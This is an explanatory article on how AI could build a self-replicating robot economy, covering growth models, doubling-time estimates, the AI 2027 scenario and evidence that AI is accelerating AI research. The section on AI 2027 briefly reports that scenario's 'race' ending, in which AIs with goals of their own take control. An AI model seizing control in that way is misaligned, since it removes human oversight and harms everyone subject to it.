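# How superintelligent AI could build a fast-growing robot economy, and what advantage its builders would gain

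## What a robot economy is, and why labour limits growth today

A robot economy is a network of mines, power plants, factories and machines, run by artificial intelligence (AI), that can reproduce itself with little or no human labour. None exists today. Factories already hold millions of robots, but people design those robots, install them, repair them and mine the metals for the next ones. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an Oxford institute, considers what would follow if AI and machines took over all of those jobs. Robot factories could then build more robot factories, and physical output could grow much faster than it does now. The note calls this an industrial explosion.

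Robots would probably reproduce as a group rather than individually. Forethought expects an array of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and can together make every machine in the array. Many of the early robots may have a human shape, because most existing equipment suits human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect special-purpose machines to displace them in the longer run, once builders can design workplaces around robots.

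Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best human experts at almost every cognitive task, including research. Both definitions cover only cognitive work, but a robot economy also requires physical work such as digging, lifting, welding and assembly.

### Capital, labour and reinvestment

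Economists divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Capital is the stock of durable things that people have made to produce other things, such as machine tools, trucks, power lines and factory buildings. Labour is the work people do. People consume part of each year's output, and businesses reinvest the rest, either to replace worn-out capital or to add more. Businesses can therefore use capital to make more capital, but not to make more workers. A steelworks, for example, can supply the steel for a second steelworks but not the crew to run it.

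Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, regards the shortage of workers as the main limit on physical production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he explains that more factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them or to operate the machines they made. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They would presumably consume a good deal even without this shortage, but it explains why extra investment adds so little growth.

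A small invented example makes the point. Take a country with 100 machines and 100 workers that produces 100 units of goods a year, where one unit is enough to build one machine. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. Output follows a formula that economists often use:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as widely accepted and supported by evidence. Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because each worker then has twice as many machines to look after.

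Now suppose a second country has robots in place of the 100 workers. Each robot does the same work as a person, costs one unit to build, and wears out as fast as a machine. The second country adds one robot for every machine.

| Machines | Output with 100 human workers | Left after replacing worn-out machines | Output with one robot per machine | Left after replacing worn-out machines and robots |
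|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 126 | 106 | 200 | 160 |
| 400 | 159 | 119 | 400 | 320 |
| 800 | 200 | 120 | 800 | 640 |
| 1,600 | 252 | 92 | 1,600 | 1,280 |

With a fixed human workforce, going from 100 machines to 200 leaves the country 16 units a year better off, but going from 400 to 800 adds only about one unit a year. Beyond that, building more makes the country poorer, because replacing the extra machines takes more output than they add. The country with robots starts out slightly worse off, because it has to replace its workforce as well as its machines, but building more of both always leaves it better off. If it uses its first 80 spare units to build 40 machines and 40 robots, output rises by 40% the next year, and it can repeat this every year. If it consumes half of the spare units, output still grows by 20% a year.

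Real economies with human workers do not stall as the first country does, because their populations grow and their methods improve. In standard theory, an economy at the technological frontier therefore needs new ideas to keep growing. Binder replies that this theory assumes workers can't be manufactured. The example supports Binder's point, since the second country grows without any change in the formula. But the example leaves out land, ore and energy, so it can't show how many times a real robot economy could double.

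How fast a robot economy can grow depends heavily on whether robots replace workers or only help them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economics paper, cites earlier work by Trammell and Korinek showing that growth driven by capital typically requires capital and labour to be "gross substitutes", meaning roughly that producers can readily use more of one in place of the other. Past machines did not meet that condition across the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that machines took over many manufacturing tasks, but each new machine still needed people to work alongside it, so human labour eventually held output back.

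However, automation could ease labour's limit on growth without being quite complete. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that they could all learn it.

### Doubling time

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. For steady growth it is

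T = ln 2 / g

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693, and g is the continuous growth rate, the rate at which the quantity compounds from moment to moment. A yearly growth rate r converts to a continuous one by g = ln(1 + r). At low rates the two are almost equal, which is why people often divide 70 by the yearly percentage to get a rough answer. At high rates the difference matters. The robot country above grows by 40% a year, so its continuous rate is 0.336 and it doubles in 2.1 years, whereas dividing 70 by 40 would give 1.75.

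The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for the world and 2.3% for the United States in 2026. At these rates, world output would double in 20 to 23 years and US output in about 30.

The number of robots grows faster. The International Federation of Robotics' *Record 2.7 million robots work in factories around the globe* (2020) gave the stock of industrial robots for 2019, and its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gave the stock for 2025. The last doubling therefore took between six and seven years, close to the six years that Forethought gives. Growth has not sped up. The stock grew by about 85% in the five years to 2019 and by about the same proportion in the next six years. At 2025's growth rate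 of 9%, the next doubling would take eight years. People build and maintain these robots, so their numbers show how fast demand and human-run factories have grown, not how fast robots could make one another.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in the farming era, rough figure from 80,000 Hours | 0.1% | about 700 years |
| United States, 2026 forecast | 2.3% | 30 years |
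| World economy, 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 9% | 8 years |
| Robot country in the example | 40% | 2.1 years |
| An economy that doubles every year | 100% | 1 year |

Growth at a constant rate, with a doubling time that never changes, is exponential. In superexponential growth the rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple version appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

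Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 16 years, the next would take 8, then 4, then 2, and output would become infinite in year 32. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the formula can describe only a period of acceleration, which lasts until some limit ends it.

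Over the long run, the human economy has accelerated. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains this pattern in terms of labour. For most of the last 10,000 years, rising output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology. More food supported more people, who also had more ideas. Then birth rates fell as countries became richer, and extra output no longer produced extra workers. In the leading economies, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

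Robots that can replace workers would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce. That alone would make exponential growth faster, as in the example, where the rate stays at 40%. 80,000 Hours explains that growth would be superexponential only if the AI workers also contributed to innovation, so that each generation had better technology than the last. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

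### Why cognitive work comes first

Most writers expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, and Forethought gives several reasons. A field such as AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy. AI can learn from the documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings that office work produces, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Work done entirely on a computer also avoids most of the delays and mishaps of handling real objects.

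AI's abilities by August 2026 followed the same order. Researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, Binder reports, while AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But Binder doubts that physical work has to lag far behind remote work, because doing every remote job would require spatial reasoning and real-time control, and an AI with those skills could also operate a robot.

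Even if robots were as skilled as AI software, their numbers would grow more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. In the meantime, people could do the physical work while AI gave them detailed instructions in real time, an arrangement Forethought calls AI-directed human labour.

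A long delay in robotics would also hold back AI. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, extra thinking eventually loses its value. Once everybody has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking each small decision, another AI chip earns less than it costs to make. Physical work is then the scarce input, and robotics becomes the most profitable investment.

### A short history of the idea

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on a machine that could build a copy of itself. It would take parts from its surroundings, assemble them according to a coded description, and then copy the description into the new machine so that it could do the same. In separate work on economics, von Neumann showed how to calculate how fast, at most, an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. Binder applies that method to modern industrial data.

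The mathematician I. J. Good described a different loop in 1966. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now means rapid growth in AI ability when AI does the research that improves AI. Unlike von Neumann's loop, which needs parts and energy, Good's needs only better designs. In current accounts of a robot economy, the two loops work together, as AI improves the machines and the machines supply more chips and power for the AI.

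In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious way to gain such an advantage, but Forethought has studied whether one country could gain it through economic growth alone, by outgrowing the rest.

### The disagreements

Writers differ widely on how fast this could happen. Some expect superintelligence to come first and build a robot economy within a few years, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. Binder argues that human-level AI and today's production methods would be enough to build one, and that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Sceptics expect automating physical work to take decades, even if AI masters cognitive work quickly.

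People also disagree about who would gain. If two countries follow the same exponential path and one starts h years earlier, its output is 2^(h/T) times the other's, where T is the doubling time. A two-year head start gives the leader about 6% more output than the follower if output doubles every 25 years, and four times as much if it doubles every year. Superexponential growth would widen the gap further, unless the follower could copy or steal what the leader had worked out. Forethought takes the possibility of copying or theft seriously, and also points out that most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so other countries might build and host most of the new robots even if American companies had a big lead in AGI.

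## The view that superintelligence would build a robot economy within a few years

Some researchers expect superintelligence to come before capable robots, and then to design the robots, plan the factories and direct the people who build them. On this view a robot economy could be growing quickly within a year or two of superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a more general version of the argument, without calendar dates.

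The argument depends on how much of the delay in today's industry comes from a shortage of skilled thinking. Engineers spend years designing a robot, testing it, finding suppliers for its parts and getting a new factory to run properly. Superintelligent AI, running as hundreds of thousands of copies, might do the thinking involved in weeks. It would still have to wait for steel to arrive and concrete to set, but it could start with the world's existing car plants, machine tools and large workforce.

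*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of one possible future, written period by period by asking what would happen next. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China compete until their AIs, which have developed goals of their own, take control. In the "slowdown" ending, an American company stops to rebuild its AI more safely and then continues racing. Both endings include a robot build-out in 2028.

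Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A median falls after the most likely year if the forecaster gives some weight to much later dates. In the story, AI goes during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

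### How better research would reach the physical world

In the slowdown ending, the fictional company OpenBrain has almost a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed by April 2028. They would do as much thinking in a year as nearly 40 million people.

Developing a working robot takes physical trials, for example to find out how a gripper behaves when it closes on a wet pipe. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognise a similar limit in AI research, where a shortage of computing power restricts the number of experiments. They estimate that AI research could go more than about 25 times faster only if AI became far better than people at choosing, ordering and learning from experiments. They claim that AI would also still need real-world trials in robotics, but many fewer than human experts would, because it would have excellent simulations and good methods for transferring skills from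 a simulation to a real machine. It would also have more data to learn from, since Tesla and other companies would have built large fleets of robots by then.

How much AI can learn from each trial is probably the biggest uncertainty in this part of the argument. Forethought warns that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will lack the physical equipment to run experiments. If robotics were one of them, OpenBrain's million researchers would spend much of 2028 waiting for test results.

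Control of the robots would improve partly because large AIs in data centres could steer them over the internet, as they do in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI in its body, which can handle most simple jobs. By May 2028 the robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement. One can enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed.

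Many of the new machines are fixed equipment rather than robots. They include machine tools, such as metal printers far more precise than today's, and chemical plants that extract useful materials from ore more cheaply. These matter because a robot economy has to expand its mines and steelworks along with its workforce, and better robot hands would do little to make steel cheaper without better furnaces.

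AI could also save time in planning. Building a factory involves a lot of waiting, for example when a crew is idle because a part hasn't arrived. In the scenario, AIs stay on the phone with every current and potential supplier, track each delivery and adjust the schedule when problems arise. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a data centre that Elon Musk built in about a tenth of the usual time, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They take Huang's statement with "a massive grain of salt", and say they would have projected much faster growth if they had fully believed it. The data centre is one of the few real precedents in their account, and filling a building with purchased chips is simpler than equipping a factory to make a new product.

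Davidson and Hadshar expect physical industry to lag behind AI even with this help. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, and the efficiency of robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI. So the two groups agree that AI would advance faster at first, and *AI 2027* differs mainly in predicting a shorter lag before industry follows.

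### From car plants to factories that supply themselves

The build-out in *AI 2027* begins with special economic zones, where officials waive permits and AI acts as the central planner. The United States and China both set up networks of these zones in 2028 because each fears the other's new weapons. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay.

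OpenBrain then converts existing car factories to make robots. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that a company with a tenth of the car plants might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by this point and could buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Kokotajlo and colleagues model the conversion on the Second World War, when governments had car factories make planes and tanks, but in their scenario it goes about five times faster. They call this speed a reasonable guess for what a million superintelligences could organise, allowing for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain.

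People do most of the physical work at first. The AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and watches through cameras as they install each piece of equipment. The workers need such close direction because the designs are generations ahead of anything they have built. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make equipment for more factories.

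In the race ending, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The slowdown ending projects the same rate by mid-2028. Both endings use "robot" broadly, and the slowdown ending's count includes self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids.

At a million robots a month, the zones would make six million in half a year, more than the total of about five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote in May 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in all.

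The scenario leaves a gap between OpenBrain's starting capacity and an output of a million robots a month. If plants made one robot for each car they used to make, that output would take every car plant in the United States, and OpenBrain starts with a tenth of them. The rest would have to come from converting more plants, building new factories, or making several robots with the capacity that used to make one car. The last option is plausible for humanoids, which weigh much less than a car, but less so for self-driving vehicles. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain would have to reach a million a month within about five months of starting the first conversions.

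After that, the robots help build newer and more efficient factories, which make better robots. The zones get ore, steel and electricity from the ordinary economy for as long as it can supply enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the new factories to make mining robots and solar panels well before they are needed, so that the zones can supply themselves by the time they are as large as the human economy. They doubt that materials would run out, because superintelligences would have found new deposits by then and might mine the seabed. In the race ending, the zones are crowded with robots and factories by late 2029, and by early 2030 they have spread over large parts of the ocean.

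### How fast such an economy would double

To estimate how fast a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself, *AI 2027* compares a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's factory in Shanghai covers 4.5 million square feet and makes 750,000 vehicles a year. At about two tons each, these weigh 1.5 million tons. The authors did not have a weight for the factory, so they used the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot the factory would weigh

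365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons

and it would make its own weight in cars in a little under five months. The real factory is probably lighter still, since a low building needs less support than a skyscraper. Even at the authors' very cautious limit of a million tons, it would take only eight months. The authors conclude that a robotic economy run by superintelligences could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year.

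The estimate leaves out the weight of the steelworks, mines and power stations needed to produce the steel, glass and many finished parts that a car plant buys. A ton of precise machine tools is also harder to make than a ton of cars. The doubling time for the whole supply chain must therefore be longer than the estimate suggests, unless AI makes the chain much more productive.

A comparison by value avoids some of these problems, because it counts only the value that manufacturers add to the materials they buy. According to the US government figures that Forethought uses, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce new capital worth as much as their own. The calculation ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half of the total. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock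 operation to more than make up for that, and think that direction by superhuman AI could make production two to four times faster. They estimate that the first doubling would take about a year or less. At the end of the same appendix, however, they say "a few years", which seems the safer estimate given how rough the method is.

*AI 2027* has economic growth speed up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, and

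20 / 32 ≈ 0.63 years

or between seven and eight months. Output would then roughly triple every year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double in about a year if they had to make everything themselves, which is 20 times faster than today's economy. Trade would speed up their growth while they are small, because they could buy steel and machines from the rest of the world and take over its old equipment. Trade would matter less as the zones grow, because they would eventually need more than the human economy could sell them.

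Even a doubling time of 0.63 years is too slow to meet the scenario's later dates. If the zones made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output then doubled every 0.63 years, they would make about 30 million more robots by early 2030. That is small compared with a world workforce of more than three billion people, even if each robot did the work of several. Covering large parts of the ocean with robots and factories by then would require much faster growth in 2029. The authors think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or less, but they base this on comparisons with plants, insects and bacteria, and offer no engineering estimate for 2029.

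### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into stages according to who or what does the physical work. People do it under AI direction in the first stage, and robots and other machines take over in the second, once AI direction can no longer raise human workers' output. Forethought expects the change to be gradual. People would keep the tasks at which they still have an advantage until robots are better than the best manual workers at everything. Early robots may specialise in making more robots because that would be very profitable.

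The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar reason that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface relative to its volume, so it can take in materials faster for its weight. Nobody has built extremely small machines that could make everything a modern economy needs. The argument for a robot economy within a few years relies only on the first two stages.

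The stage of AI-directed human labour matters most for timing because it requires no new robots. Companies could in principle start it as soon as AI was good enough, although Forethought notes that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the speed. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage, which it calculates by multiplying three gains (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and rounding down.

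The first gain, a doubling, comes from making ordinary workers as good as the best. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The pay range is weaker evidence because it compares the top with the bottom rather than the average, and because pay varies between places and trades. Instructions through an earpiece cannot give a worker the strength or practised hands of the best colleague, but AI might find methods that no worker uses today. A doubling is therefore possible, but it is at the top of the range that the studies support.

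The factor of three comes from better management, based on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. This gain is the least certain. Top firms probably employ better workers, so part of their lead is already counted in the first factor. They may also have newer machines or products that sell at higher prices, which other firms would not get from better planning.

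The final doubling comes from people who move into manual work after AI takes over their office jobs. Davidson and Hadshar think the increase could "easily" be that large. Even if every cognitive worker switched, the number of manual workers would double only where cognitive workers had made up at least half of the workforce. Many of them would be too old, unwilling or in the wrong place.

Another problem with multiplying the gains is that more workers and faster workers need more machines, which would take time to build. The production formula from the previous section, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the number of machines stays the same and the effective amount of labour rises fourfold, output rises by a factor of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5. A threefold gain from better management then brings the total increase to a factor of about 7.6. The table compares this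 with a more cautious set of invented figures.

| | Forethought's figures | More cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 4.5 |
| With the same number of machines | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Factories could make up some of the difference by running their machines day and night, as they do in *AI 2027*. A gain of three to eight times therefore seems easier to defend than a gain of ten. Even a threefold rise would amount to more than one and a half doublings, without any new robots, in an economy that now doubles every 20 or 30 years, though it would happen only once.

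### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

None of this would happen in the next few years unless AI first took over AI research. By late 2026 there was some evidence of how close that was. The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave it a large amount of private data.

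Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which matches 2^0.8 (about 1.74).

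To make overall progress 1.7 times faster, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by a good deal more than that, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow just because researchers work faster. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7 times overall speed-up puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it warns that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

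Figures on code output are easier to find but are a weaker measure of research speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, argues that a large rise in the amount of code a company writes need not speed up its research equally. If researchers spent half their time coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would only double the speed of their projects. This objection only partly applies to METR's estimate, which is of how fast AI models improved, not how much code went into them.

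Anthropic's own statements are consistent with METR's estimate. The company has promised extra precautions if AI doubles the speed of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

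Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, and said that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. At the end of November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

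The two statements may be compatible. "Recursive self-improvement" often means AI that improves itself without people, but the article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. AI could help with each of those jobs while a slower step, such as running large experiments, still limited the overall pace. Google DeepMind may also have been behind Anthropic in this respect, or have measured the effect differently. In any case, the best evidence for a large speed-up came from a single company.

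The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in response to that evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Coding counts as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company with AI at that level would do better to rely on it alone than to employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

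In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached these dates by several methods. Extending Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research and development AI had automated gave late 2027, while extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work gave mid-2028. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027, but it gave a later date once they also accounted for how little AI had sped things up in May.

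These methods are not fully independent, because METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. The main model had also just failed a test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Progress was faster than the model predicted, which supports their decision to move the dates earlier but also gives less reason to trust the model's later forecasts.

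If the November forecasts are right, AI research is moving at least as fast as *AI 2027* supposed, and superintelligence could arrive early enough for a robot build-out in 2028. The forecasts don't include a date for the build-out, because an AI could reach the research milestone without having controlled a robot.

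## The view that human-level AI and today's production methods are enough

In an August 2026 essay, Binder concludes that a robot economy could double about once a year without superintelligence. He assumes AGI and factories that keep making things the way American factories did in 2017. In his scenario, the AI only replaces the workers and does not design better robots or find cheaper ways to make steel.

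Binder sets no date for any of this. He writes that current AI systems are not close to AGI, that his attempts to automate his own job have failed, and that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Binder also thinks that existing robot hardware is good enough to do skilled physical work when something competent controls it. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance because the arms could neither see nor think. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery.

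### Input-output tables

Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their purchases, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. The latest detailed set covers 2017 and divides the economy into 402 industries. Entries might include the value of the electricity bought by aluminium smelters or the aluminium bought by aircraft makers. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. These tables cover the whole supply chain, unlike the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*.

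Binder sets out the mathematics in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Three tables of numbers describe how industries produce:

- A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- D gives the goods that each industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.
- B gives the capital that each industry must own in order to produce a dollar of output a year.

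If x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate, an economy that consumes nothing and does not trade must satisfy

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after industries have taken their materials and replacements. The right side is the new capital that all of them need to grow at the rate g.

With a single industry, the equation reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

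g = (1 − a − d) / b

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, d = 0.05 and b = 0.6, 50 cents of each dollar of output goes back into production as materials and 5 cents replaces worn-out machines, leaving a surplus of 45 cents. Another dollar of yearly output requires 60 cents of new capital. Output therefore grows at a rate of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.75 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months. If people consume half of the surplus, the growth rate halves and doubling takes about 22 months.

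With hundreds of industries, the growth rate also depends on their relative sizes. A country with many robot factories and few power stations would soon run short of electricity. Von Neumann's method gives the highest rate at which all industries can keep growing together. For tables like these, only one value of g corresponds to a mix in which every industry has a positive output, and that value is the maximum growth rate.

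The fastest-growing mix looks very different from the present US economy, as these shares of output from Binder's series show.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
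| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Robots and the data centres that control them make up less than 2% of output. Most of the work of a robot economy would go into buildings, machines and metal.

### How fast the economy doubles

With the 2017 tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The 20-month figure probably leaves out construction delays, since it implies a doubling time of ten months with full reinvestment.

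The technical series, which uses 398 of the industries, shows how much each cost matters. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds a cost to those above it. In the last column, plants run day and night except for maintenance, as they might in a war.

| Costs included | Years to double, plants used as now | Years to double, plants running day and night |
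|---|---|---|
| Materials and capital only, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. The figure of about a year is for an economy that reinvests its whole surplus, which no country has ever done. For the last row, Binder uses economists' standard model of saving, in which the best growth rate is (g − ρ)/θ, where ρ measures people's impatience and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2, so patient people would reinvest between half and all of the surplus. Binder doubts that this model would describe saving in such a fast-changing economy, and he expects rivalry between firms and countries to push reinvestment up.

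Construction delays slow growth because new capital comes from the smaller economy of an earlier date. If capital takes τ years to come into use, the example with one industry becomes

g = 0.75 × e^(−gτ)

A six-month delay then raises the doubling time from 11 months to about 15, and a one-year delay to about 18. For the table above, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the building time, because builders use their materials gradually.

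The result is similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries, and set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data looked unreliable. The other 16 had an average doubling time of 1.3 years, the same as the US figure calculated the same way, and Germany had the longest at 1.8 years. He could not find reliable data for China, but he told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

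### Starting from today's economy

A country could not grow at the maximum rate as soon as it had AGI, because it would have too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with this transition, beginning with a simple model. Investors put a fraction f of national output Y into a separate robot sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. After t years its capital is

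K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The US spends about 13% of its national output on physical capital, including housing. If all of that went into the robot sector, the sector would produce as much as the rest of the economy after about five years. If only 0.1% of national output went into it, that would take about twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven years because the sector's growth compounds.

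The simple model treats all capital as alike, so Binder also built a fuller one with 71 industries. In it, a planner directs every industry to expand the economy as fast as possible without letting consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and primary metals double within months. Among the industries that matter for growth, utilities, which supply the electricity, grow most slowly. Electricity generation needs about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, more than ten times the ratio in the one-industry example. The industry is also already large, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect.

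| Case | Years until utilities' output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Plants used as now, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Plants running day and night, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Day and night, half-year delay, at most 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
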